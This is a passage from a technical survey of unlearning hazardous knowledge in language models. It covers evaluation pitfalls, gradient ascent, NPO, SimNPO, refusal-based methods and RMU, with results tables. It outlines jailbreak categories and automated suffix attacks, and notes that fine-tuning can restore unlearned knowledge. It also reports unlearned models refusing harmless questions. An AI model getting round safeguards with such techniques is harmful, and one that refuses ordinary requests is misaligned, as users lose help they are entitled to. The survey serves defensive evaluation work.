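| Seen | How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door? | The training failed even on its own examples |
| Reworded | What's a way into the house next door without a key? | The model learned the wording more than the meaning |
| Unseen | How do I get into a stranger's car? | The effect did not extend to related harm |
| Unseen, with a new type of jailbreak | The car question inside a framing absent from training | The effect depends on how the request looks |

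For a targeted method, the reworded requests matter most. A broad method is supposed to cover harm that nobody listed, so a developer can only judge it on unseen requests, ideally including whole categories of harm left out of training. It is not always obvious which requests count as unseen. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of the unlearning data because they wanted methods that generalise from limited samples. But their biology forget set includes the papers from which the experts wrote the questions, so the unlearning data still contains much of the questions' content.

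Testing with plain requests is not enough either, because the 20 types of jailbreak prompt that Sasaki and colleagues tried made harmful answers much more common. Jailbreak prompts may use role-play, claim a legitimate purpose, translate or encode the request, or spread it over several messages. Attacks can also be automated, with a search algorithm adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens and adjusting it until the model complies.

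A test should include types of attack that the developer did not use in training, not just new examples of the same types. A model trained on many role-plays may recognise another role-play but still answer an encoded request. Reporting the attack success rate separately for each type also helps, because an attacker will use whichever works best, and an average over 20 types can hide one that nearly always succeeds.

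### How a judge can err

A judge model follows written instructions on what counts as harmful, but it can still make mistakes. It may pass a reply that apologises and then gives harmful instructions, or miss harmful content in a language it handles badly. It may also count a useless reply as harmful because the tone is compliant. This mistake could be common after unlearning, when a model may agree to help and then produce nonsense. Testers should decide beforehand whether such replies count as harmful, because a confident but wrong answer is a success in a test of knowledge but may be a failure in a test of behaviour.

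Even a fairly good judge can distort a low ASR. Suppose a model answers 20 of 1,000 requests harmfully, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The judge will flag 18 of the harmful replies and about 29 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported ASR is then 4.7%, more than twice the true 2%, and most of the flagged replies are harmless. If the same model had answered 500 of the requests harmfully before unlearning, the judge would have reported about 46.5%, slightly below the true 50%.

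People should therefore label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs enough harmful replies to measure how many the judge misses, and a random sample of 200 replies from the model above would contain only about four. It should also include replies from the unlearned model, because its errors may be unlike anything in the original model's output.

### What no successes in 100 requests can show

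An ASR of 0% is easy to over-interpret. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no successes in 100 attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If 100 requests produce no harmful replies, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. For larger tests, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests. Bringing it below 1% takes 299 requests without a harmful reply, and bringing it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the judge misses one harmful reply in five, the limit for 100 requests rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

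In one robustness test, Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on an unlearned model with two requests, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, and the attack failed on both. They rightly call the experiment qualitative, because with no successes in two independent attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is 78%.

The number of prompts can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Combining 100 requests with 20 jailbreak types gives 2,000 prompts, but if the model resists one role-play about lock-picking, it will probably resist the next. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, whereas an attacker searches for whatever works and can try repeatedly. If the true rate of harmful answers is 3% and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of getting at least one. A pass mark for a public chatbot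 should therefore account for how many attempts a user can make before somebody notices.

### What the model must still do

Most studies check utility first with MMLU, which uses four-option questions like WMDP's. It takes little compute, but a model can do reasonably well on it without being able to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates the model's replies over several turns. When they applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method, to Zephyr-7B, multiple-choice tests alone would have missed most of the damage. The model's MMLU score fell moderately, from 58.1% to 51.2%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

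The subjects nearest to the forget set need their own pass marks, because an overall average can hide a drop in accuracy on them. For WMDP, these subjects are MMLU's virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science. A 100-question test of one subject has a margin of error of nearly ten points when accuracy is around 50%, so it can detect a collapse in accuracy but not a small loss.

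Unlearning can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) describes two test sets for this. XSTest contrasts 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, and OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts for detecting excessive refusal, with toxic ones as controls. Both were made for safety training in general, but after unlearning, a model may answer a harmless question with gibberish or an evasive reply instead of a refusal, so the judge should count every failure to help. The tester also needs the original model's results on the same prompts, because that model may already have refused some of them.

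### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Like Hu and colleagues, Kale and Harris object that standard benchmarks test forgetting and utility on unrelated questions. Their benchmark, also called ConceptGuard, consists of 2,583 pairs of answers about 68 dual-use concepts, which people can use for harm or for good. Each pair contains a harmful answer and a harmless answer about the same concept.

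They started from a public dataset of dangerous prompts with harmful answers by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 identified the concept behind each prompt and excluded concepts it considered inherently malicious, such as bioterrorism. For each remaining prompt, it wrote a harmless question about the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. Two graduate students supervised the process and checked samples. Cybersecurity is the most frequent concept, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering with 219.

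In the experiments, Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on both halves of the pairs, so that it learned the harmful answers as well as the harmless ones, and then applied an unlearning method to the harmful half. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored how harmful the replies to harmful questions were and how helpful the replies to harmless ones were. Their main measure, contextual separation, is the average helpfulness score minus the average harmfulness score. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include:

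| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with RMU, the best of four methods here | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Original, fine-tuned on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Original, fine-tuned on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

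Unlearning removed much of the harmful behaviour, but the unlearned model was still far from one that had never seen the harmful answers. As with TOFU, this comparison is possible because the experimenters themselves added the material to be forgotten. Results also varied by concept, and a developer can't assume that a concept that was easy to separate in one model will be easy in another. Automation was among the three worst-separated concepts for all four methods on Llama, but among the three best for three of the methods on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B.

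Separation, which is helpfulness minus harmfulness, should not replace the two scores themselves. A model with a helpfulness of 0.22 and a harmfulness of 0.08 has a separation of 0.14. A model with a helpfulness of 0.65 and a harmfulness of 0.51 would have the same separation but be far more dangerous. The harmfulness score is also not an attack success rate, because an average of 0.2 could mean that one reply in five was fully harmful or that all of them were mildly harmful.

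The exact figures may be unreliable. The original Llama model, an ordinary chatbot, scored only 0.26 for helpfulness on harmless questions, and training on GPT-5's answers raised this to 0.67. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5 and may partly reward GPT-5's style. Kale and Harris acknowledge this possibility, though two annotators checked the judges on 200 responses. Because different models wrote the harmful and harmless answers, a model might learn to tell them apart by style. The test questions come from the training answers, so they are closer to reworded requests than to unseen ones. The paper describes the results as averages over three seeds in one place and as single runs in another, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

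In the last row of the table, fine-tuning on harmless answers and refusals gave better separation than any of the unlearning methods. Kale and Harris found the same on Qwen-2.5-3B. They caution that the comparison is unequal because refusal training had extra examples of how to respond to exactly these harmful prompts. Still, the result shows that a model can do well on a test of behaviour without any attempt to remove what it knows. A developer who claims to have removed knowledge therefore has to include tests that a model trained only to refuse would fail.

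## Making listed text less probable: gradient ascent and its successors

The most direct way to unlearn a forget set is to fine-tune the model so that the texts in it become less probable. Nearly all methods of this kind minimise a sum of two losses, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write in this form:

L(θ) = average of ℓ_f(y | x; θ) over the forget set + λ × average of ℓ_r(y | x; θ) over the retain set

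Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for the text that follows it. The forgetting loss ℓ_f is low when the model assigns y a low probability. The retention loss ℓ_r is low when the model still predicts the retain texts well. The retention weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much retention counts.

Most researchers use the ordinary training loss, −log p(y | x), for ℓ_r. The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for every possible next token have moved from the original model's. Using KL divergence requires keeping a copy of the original model during training. The ordinary loss preserved more utility in most of the comparisons by Yuan and colleagues.

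### Why gradient ascent runs away

Gradient ascent uses ℓ_f = log p(y | x), the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. When combined with a retention loss, it is often called gradient difference.

To see what it does, consider a single position in the text. The model gives each token j in its vocabulary a score z_j, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. For the correct token c:

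p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating gives

∂ log p_c / ∂z_c = 1 − p_c, and ∂ log p_c / ∂z_j = −p_j for any other token j

Each step of gradient ascent lowers the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives that token. If the token is "Paris", this factor is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, 0.5 at 0.5, and 0.99 at 0.01. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, so its updates to the logit shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten, and it has no natural stopping point because log p has no minimum. The model's other predictions also change because they depend on the same weights.

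The lost probability also goes mainly to the likeliest remaining tokens, because, by the second derivative above, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.90, "Lyon" 0.08 and "Rome" 0.02. The logit for "Lyon" initially rises four times as fast as the one for "Rome", and by the time the probability of "Paris" is close to zero, "Lyon" has more than 0.80. More generally, *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) notes that lowering the target token's probability does not guarantee a more uncertain prediction. Shared weights complicate this in a real network, but the effect may help explain why badly damaged models repeat a single token.

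Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves away from the original model at a constant rate, however long it runs. When they used it to try to remove 1% of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, the model came closest to the retrained one at the sixth training step and deteriorated sharply afterwards. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no pattern that would predict when to stop.

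Adding a retention loss doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. After Yuan and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the authors, the model correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then wrote "work" over and over. The answer still received a perfect ROUGE-L score. Liao and colleagues used gradient difference to make Zephyr-7B unlearn the WMDP biology documents. The resulting model produced the same string of slashes and asterisks for questions about the vaccinia virus and the founding of Israel. Its accuracy was close to chance on both MMLU (26.9%) and WMDP biology.

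### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimisation (NPO) from DPO by treating each forget text as a rejected answer and dropping the preferred answer from the loss. Let r be the probability that the model now gives the whole text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss for that text is

ℓ_NPO = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

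where β is a positive setting, 0.1 in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. The loss approaches zero as r does and cannot go lower. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, the model is the original one, so r = 1 and w = 1. With β = 0.1, when the text has become ten times less probable, r^β = 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79, so w ≈ 1.59 / 1.79 ≈ 0.89. The table continues the calculation for the same β. Its last column gives the typical probability of each token in a 50-token text, as a share of its original value.

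| r | r^0.1 | Weight w | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 95% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 0.18 | 63% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 40% |

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long text can reach a ratio of 10⁻²⁰ through modest changes to each token. In a 50-token text, the push has almost disappeared when each token is still 40% as probable as before. In a five-token answer, each token would have to become 10,000 times less probable for the push to weaken as much. As β approaches zero, w stays near 1 for longer and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

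Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the same simple classifier, NPO's distance from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their main measure on TOFU was forget quality. For each question about a forgotten author, they divided the average probability of wrong answers by that of a paraphrased right answer. They used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they removed 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retention loss passed this threshold while keeping most of the model's utility.

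When Fan and colleagues made a model unlearn 5% of the authors in TOFU, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.79, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for gradient ascent. TOFU's overall utility score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 with NPO, but to zero with gradient ascent. However, NPO did considerable damage near the forget set that the overall score doesn't reflect. On questions about authors the model was supposed to remember, the ROUGE-L score with NPO fell from 0.98 to 0.47.

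Forget quality can also mislead. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no difference, which does not prove that there is none. The measure also uses only probabilities and ignores the text the model writes. After two passes through the data, one of Yuan and colleagues' own models had a forget quality of 0.29, well above the threshold, but it answered a forgotten question with random fragments of words and code.

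NPO's fading weight can leave forgetting incomplete. When Yuan and colleagues trained for twice as long, NPO forgot no more than before. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that NPO models can leak considerable forgotten content when they sample their answers instead of always taking the most probable token.

When Liao and colleagues asked an NPO model in Spanish about bacterial secretion systems, its Spanish answer described a woman's tumour operation. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than they suggest, because it shows that the model could still write fluently when prompted in Spanish but not that it still knew the biology.

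The weight gives no protection at the start, when it equals 1 for every text. Fan and colleagues found that most weights stayed near 1 during the first pass through the data, when NPO also lost more utility than their own method. Repeated unlearning brings the problem back. Yuan and colleagues removed 1% of the authors at a time and used the latest model as the reference for each round, which reset r to 1. Utility fell to nearly zero within a few rounds. Keeping the first model as the reference throughout stabilised utility, though at a lower level than with their own methods.

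### What SimNPO changes

Fan and colleagues trace several of these problems to the comparison with the original model. NPO tries to reduce the probability of every forget text by a similar factor, even if the model hardly knew some of them. Long texts also produce large gradients simply because they contain more tokens. Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the original model from the loss and divides by length. With its optional margin set to zero, as they recommend, the loss for a text of |y| tokens is

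ℓ_SimNPO = (2/β) × log(1 + p(y | x)^(β/|y|))

and the weight on the gradient becomes

w′ = (1/|y|) × 2p^(β/|y|) / (1 + p^(β/|y|))

The quantity p^(1/|y|) is the typical probability of one token. If two texts of equal length have typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, NPO initially gives both a weight of 1. For β = 1, SimNPO initially gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.10, before dividing both by the length. SimNPO therefore emphasizes short texts and texts with high token probabilities more than NPO does.

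This fits Fan and colleagues' results on TOFU, where NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. SimNPO raised the overall forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, but both figures pass easily, and a higher p-value does not reliably measure how much closer a model is to the retrained one. Their results on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books, are more informative. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, the original model scored 62.9 and a retrained model scored 33.3. NPO lowered the score to 56.9, about one-fifth of the way to the retrained model's score, and SimNPO lowered it to 44.8, about three-fifths of the way. On questions about retained news, the original scored 54.3, SimNPO 39.7 and NPO 37.6. SimNPO did better than NPO on both sets of questions, but it still lost over a quarter of the original model's score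 on retained news.

Researchers continue to use SimNPO, but not always in the same way. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no retention objective, whereas Fan and colleagues combine it with the ordinary retention loss. Results reported for SimNPO may therefore come from quite different training.

### Specifying what replaces the answer

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO define what the model should stop producing, but not what it should produce instead. One of two remedies tried by Yuan and colleagues is to train the model towards maximum entropy on the forget set, so that every token in the vocabulary is equally probable as the next one. This goal has a definite end point, so the loss can't diverge, but the model is intended to produce gibberish on forgotten questions. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* proposes a version that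 needs less computation because it evens out only the most probable tokens. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* instead recommends lowering entropy on forgotten subjects, so that repeated sampling gives nearly the same answer every time. Either raising or lowering entropy can prevent leaks, but lowering it helps only if the remaining answer is harmless.

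The other way is to train the model to give a replacement answer. The simplest version pairs each forget question with one of 100 refusals, such as "I don't know", chosen at random, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. As in the tests by Ye and colleagues, the refusals spread to questions that the model should still answer. When Yuan and colleagues did this for 5% of the TOFU authors, with an ordinary retention loss, the model's ROUGE-L score on the remaining authors fell to 0.01, and it scored zero on questions about world facts.

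The retention loss failed because it rewards the right answer without directly penalising a refusal. The model almost never gave the right answers to retained questions, yet the average probability of their tokens was 0.74. Each token's probability is calculated given the correct earlier tokens, so a model can switch to a refusal at the first token and leave the rest of the right answer fairly probable.

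Yuan and colleagues therefore designed an answer-preservation loss for the retain set. For a retained question with right answer y and refusal y′, it is

ℓ_AP = (1/β) × log(1 + (p(y′ | x) / p(y | x))^β)

Reducing it makes the refusal less probable and the answer more probable. This effect is small while the answer is far more probable than the refusal, and grows if the refusal's probability gets closer to the answer's.

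They tested these methods on knowledge that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had about real people. They chose 20 people for the model to forget, 20 to use in the retention loss and another 20 to measure utility. Utility and forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last two columns show the average over five general tests and the score on one of them, the quiz TriviaQA.

| Method | Utility on other people | Forgetting | General tests | TriviaQA |
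|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 56.6% | 51.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 36.8% | 7.4% |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 52.9% | 48.5% |
| "I don't know" | 0.00 | 0.82 | 49.3% | 24.8% |
| "I don't know" with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 49.9% | 33.6% |

All the unlearning methods except the last used the ordinary retention loss. NPO scored zero on TriviaQA, even though the same model still solved 69% of grade-school maths problems. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA's short questions and answers resemble the forget set too closely. Maximum entropy looks best overall, but Yuan and colleagues were testing their own methods with their own measures, and the experiment did not test the removal of hazardous knowledge.

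Refusal training left the answers it was meant to remove fairly probable. In the TOFU test where 5% of the authors were to be forgotten, the average probability of the correct tokens on questions about those authors was 0.60 after plain refusal training and 0.71 when answer preservation was added. It was 0.09 after NPO and 0.02 after maximum-entropy training.

### Refusals with reasons

Liao and colleagues attribute the excess of refusals to training examples that don't show the model where the forbidden subject ends. In their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, receives each forget text and a description of the subject to remove. It writes out its reasoning about why the request falls within that subject, then a polite refusal that offers a harmless alternative. The target model learns to produce both. The full loss is

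L_TRU = L_target + α × L_GD

where L_target is the ordinary training loss on the reasoning and refusal, and L_GD is gradient difference on the original forget and retain texts. They set α to 0.1.

A judge model scored answers from 0 to 10. On WMDP biology, TRU averaged 7.0 for unlearning quality, which combines relevance, refusal and helpfulness, while none of the other methods exceeded 2.3. This comparison favours TRU, because most of the others never train the model to refuse. Liao and colleagues report that TRU's average retention score was almost the same as the original model's 4.2. But within that average, readability rose from 5.5 to 7.1, while specificity fell from 3.5 to 2.6 and logic from 3.6 to 2.9.

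TRU compares less favourably on standard tests. If the WMDP column in the results is an error rate, as it appears to be, TRU left accuracy at 33% on WMDP biology and 46% on MMLU. RMU, which changes internal activations, left it at 31% and 57%. TRU therefore improves how the model declines to answer, but not how much it forgets or keeps.

The reasoning seems to limit unnecessary refusals. When Liao and colleagues trained on the refusals alone, the unlearning score rose to 9.0 but specificity fell to 0.15. That model refused to explain a term from Tendai Buddhism on the grounds that the text contained sensitive information about pathogens. The model trained with the full method answered the question.

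TRU depends heavily on the description of what to remove. When Liao and colleagues changed the subject from "author profile" to "personal information" in a TOFU test, specificity fell from 4.2 to 2.3, and the model declined to say when the Titanic sank because the question might concern private individuals. Describing a subject as "biological information" could cause similar trouble with ordinary biology. TRU also depends on the gradient-difference term, without which the unlearning score on WMDP biology fell from 7.0 to 3.0.

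### Choosing the retention weight

Raising the retention weight λ can improve forgetting as well as utility. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 while using NPO to remove 10% of the TOFU authors. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until λ reached about 2 and then fell. They conjecture that the retention loss preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as the retrained model does. This benefit may not apply when the goal is for the model to decline to answer.

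The best value also depends on the task. They used λ = 5 to remove 50% of the authors and λ = 12 to remove 90%. Values from different papers aren't always directly comparable, because some researchers weight the forgetting loss instead. Yuan and colleagues gave their maximum-entropy loss a weight of 0.1 on TOFU and 0.5 on real people, which corresponds to λ = 10 and λ = 2.

To see how λ interacts with the forgetting loss, suppose the same text appears in both sets, with equal weight in the two averages. Gradient ascent and the ordinary retention loss then push in exactly opposite directions, with strengths in the ratio 1 to λ. If λ is below 1, the text's probability keeps falling toward zero, and if λ is above 1, the model never forgets the text. With NPO, the two pushes balance when w = λ. For λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this happens when r^β = 1/3, so the text ends up about 59,000 times less probable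 than before. Real forget and retain sets overlap only partly, but this balance is one reason NPO is easier to tune.

A sensible procedure is to try several values, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and save the model at several points in each run. The developer discards every version that fails a utility pass mark, picks the one that has forgotten most and tests it on fresh questions. Certain signs help to show what has gone wrong:

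| Sign | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens, or the same output for unrelated questions | The forgetting loss dominates | Raise λ, or stop earlier |
| Neighbouring subjects get worse while the general average holds | The retain set doesn't cover them | Add texts on those subjects, then adjust λ |
| Forget texts barely become less probable from the start | λ is too high, or the two sets overlap | Lower λ, or separate the sets |
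| Forgetting stalls, and right answers still appear in repeated samples | NPO's push has faded | Lower β, or change the forgetting loss |
| Refusals of harmless questions | The replacement answer has spread | Penalise refusals on the retain set |

Forgetting can stall because λ is high or because the NPO weight w has become small. Calculating w for the forget texts helps to distinguish these causes. If w is still near 1, the retention term is probably limiting forgetting. If w is near 0.02, lowering β will help more than lowering λ. At r = 10⁻²⁰, for example, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises w from 0.02 to 0.18. A lower β also brings NPO closer to gradient ascent, so the developer should check again for repeated tokens and lost utility.

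## Changing the model's internal representations of a listed subject

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO compute their losses from a model's output probabilities. Methods that Qiu and colleagues call activation-based instead compute the loss from activations inside the model. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP questions in 2024. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods.

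### Hidden activations

A language model has a stack of layers; Zephyr-7B has 32. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer then revises the vectors and passes them to the next. These intermediate vectors are called hidden activations, or representations. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. For the last layer to favour "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" must contain enough information about France.

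A model's activations depend on the text it is processing, even though its weights are the same for every text. RMU changes some of the weights so that text about a hazardous subject produces activations that the later layers, which RMU leaves unchanged, can't use. Other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

### RMU step by step

The procedure by Li and colleagues has these steps:

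1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
2. Choose a layer ℓ and draw a random vector u whose entries are all positive. Scale u to length 1 and keep it fixed throughout training.
3. Run a forget text through the model and measure how far each token's activation at layer ℓ is from c·u, where c is a chosen scale.
4. Run a retain text through both models and measure how far the new activations at layer ℓ are from the original ones.
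5. Combine the two measurements into one loss, and adjust the weights of the MLPs in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ to reduce it.
6. Repeat for a few hundred batches, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

Let h(t) be the updated model's activation for token t at layer ℓ, and h₀(t) the original model's. The losses are

L_forget = average over forget-text tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-text tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

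L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so both losses are averages of squared distances. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget token with the activation (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the forget loss. If training moves a retain token from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9), it adds only 0.02 to the retain loss, but multiplying by a retention weight α of 1,200 raises this to 24.

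The gradient on a forget token's activation is proportional to the activation's distance from the target, so it shrinks as the activation gets closer and is zero at the target. RMU therefore has an end point, unlike gradient ascent.

Li and colleagues had collected texts on ordinary biology and computing for the retain set, but they found that RMU worked better with Wikitext. Texts too similar to the forget set seemed to restore the knowledge that training was meant to remove. But with Wikitext, the loss doesn't specify which parts of virology or computer security the model should keep.

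### What the layer, the scale and the retention weight control

The layer ℓ determines where in the model the disruption happens. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B, all fairly early. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can choose the layer where they measure the loss separately from the layers they train, because the training signal passes backwards to whichever earlier layers they allow to change.

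The scale c sets the length of the target vector. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two models. In their first version of the method, they steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Further tests suggested that the effect came from making the activations longer and that the direction hardly mattered, so they switched to a random direction. On Yi-34B, the activations for hazardous text became much longer after about 200 training steps, while those for ordinary biology and computing stayed close to their original length.

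In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why this disrupts the output. They assume that unlearning moves every forget token's activation to c·u plus a small random error, and derive that the next-token scores then become partly random. The model has little confidence in any token and produces wrong or nonsensical text. A larger c may increase this randomness, but they could not prove it because the later layers are too complicated to analyse fully.

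They also found that RMU doesn't reduce the forget loss properly when the original activations are longer than c, which makes it less effective in middle and late layers. Late layers also need a larger disturbance to produce the same effect. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of the original activation's length. With a multiple of 5, for example, an activation of length 20 gets a target of length 100.

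The retention weight α determines how strongly training penalizes changes to activations on retain text. Li and colleagues used 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. These values are hard to interpret without knowing c, because when c is much larger than the original activations, doubling it roughly quadruples the initial forget loss, and a value of α that worked before may be too small.

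Settings also transfer badly between tasks. *REVS* (2024) tuned a version of RMU to remove email addresses and social security numbers. On Llama-3-8B, the best c was 1 for social security numbers and 1,000 for email addresses. On GPT-J-6B, it was 1,000 for social security numbers and 0.16 for email addresses. A poor result for RMU may therefore be due more to the tuning than to the method.

Some researchers object to the random target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it as unselective and instead moves only the activation features that matter most for the forget text. *Forget What Comes Next* objects that RMU collapses all forget text to a single point. Its alternative only makes the activations uninformative about the next token, so the model can still distinguish, for example, an actor from a literature professor.

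The choice of direction can also have side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced u with a vector associated with truthfulness, and both models it tested unlearned and also became more truthful on a standard test. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that direction hardly matters for forgetting, but it means developers should check what else the chosen direction changes.

### The first results

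Li and colleagues applied RMU to three of the stronger open models of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after unlearning, where random guessing would score 25%. MT-Bench, the conversation test, has its own scale.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
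| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
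| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

None of the three earlier methods tested came close to RMU. On Zephyr-7B, the best of them left accuracy on biology questions at 43.8%, and all three reduced MMLU accuracy or conversational ability far more than RMU did. But two of the three came from image classification, so the baselines were weak. Papers on newer methods claim improvements over RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on both models tested, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

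These results apply to models answering questions in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. They found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity documents restored the score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this recovery to the directions in which RMU moves the activations and proposes a hardened variant.

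### Losses in neighbouring subjects

RMU's clearest unintended effect was on virology. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored lower on MMLU's introductory virology questions than on the hazardous biology questions that RMU was meant to affect. Zephyr-7B retained essentially no measurable knowledge of introductory virology. It also seems to have lost about half of its computer security knowledge, if scores are converted to knowledge in the same way as for WMDP.

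College biology and college computer science were damaged much less, which suggests that the damage depends on how much a subject overlaps with the forget documents. Using Wikitext as the retain set probably also contributed to the damage, and Li and colleagues encourage others to find ways to use the ordinary biology and computing texts.

RMU was also tested on harmless subjects, with textbooks as forget sets for Zephyr-7B. The tests measured accuracy in both the forgotten subject and a related one that the model was supposed to retain.

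| Forgotten subject | Its accuracy | Related subject | Its accuracy | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |

Some of the fall in the last column is intended, because MMLU includes the forgotten subjects. Removing economics left econometrics mostly intact, perhaps because econometrics depends more on statistics. Jurisprudence, which shares most of its vocabulary with law, lost about three-quarters of its score above chance. Testing is therefore probably most needed for neighbouring subjects that use the same terms as the forgotten one.

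### How a sample can cover a subject

NPO makes particular sequences of tokens less probable, whereas RMU's forget loss doesn't depend on which token comes next. RMU gives every token in every forget document the same target, so the easiest thing for the trained layers to learn is probably to detect the subject and disrupt whatever follows. New text on the subject should then trigger the same disruption, even if it shares no sentences with the forget set.

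The cybersecurity results support this. The forget documents were GitHub passages found by keyword and contained no exam questions, yet accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell close to chance in all three models. By contrast, when Ye and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about famous people, its multiple-choice answers about those people hardly changed. The biology results are weaker evidence because the forget documents included the papers the questions were based on.

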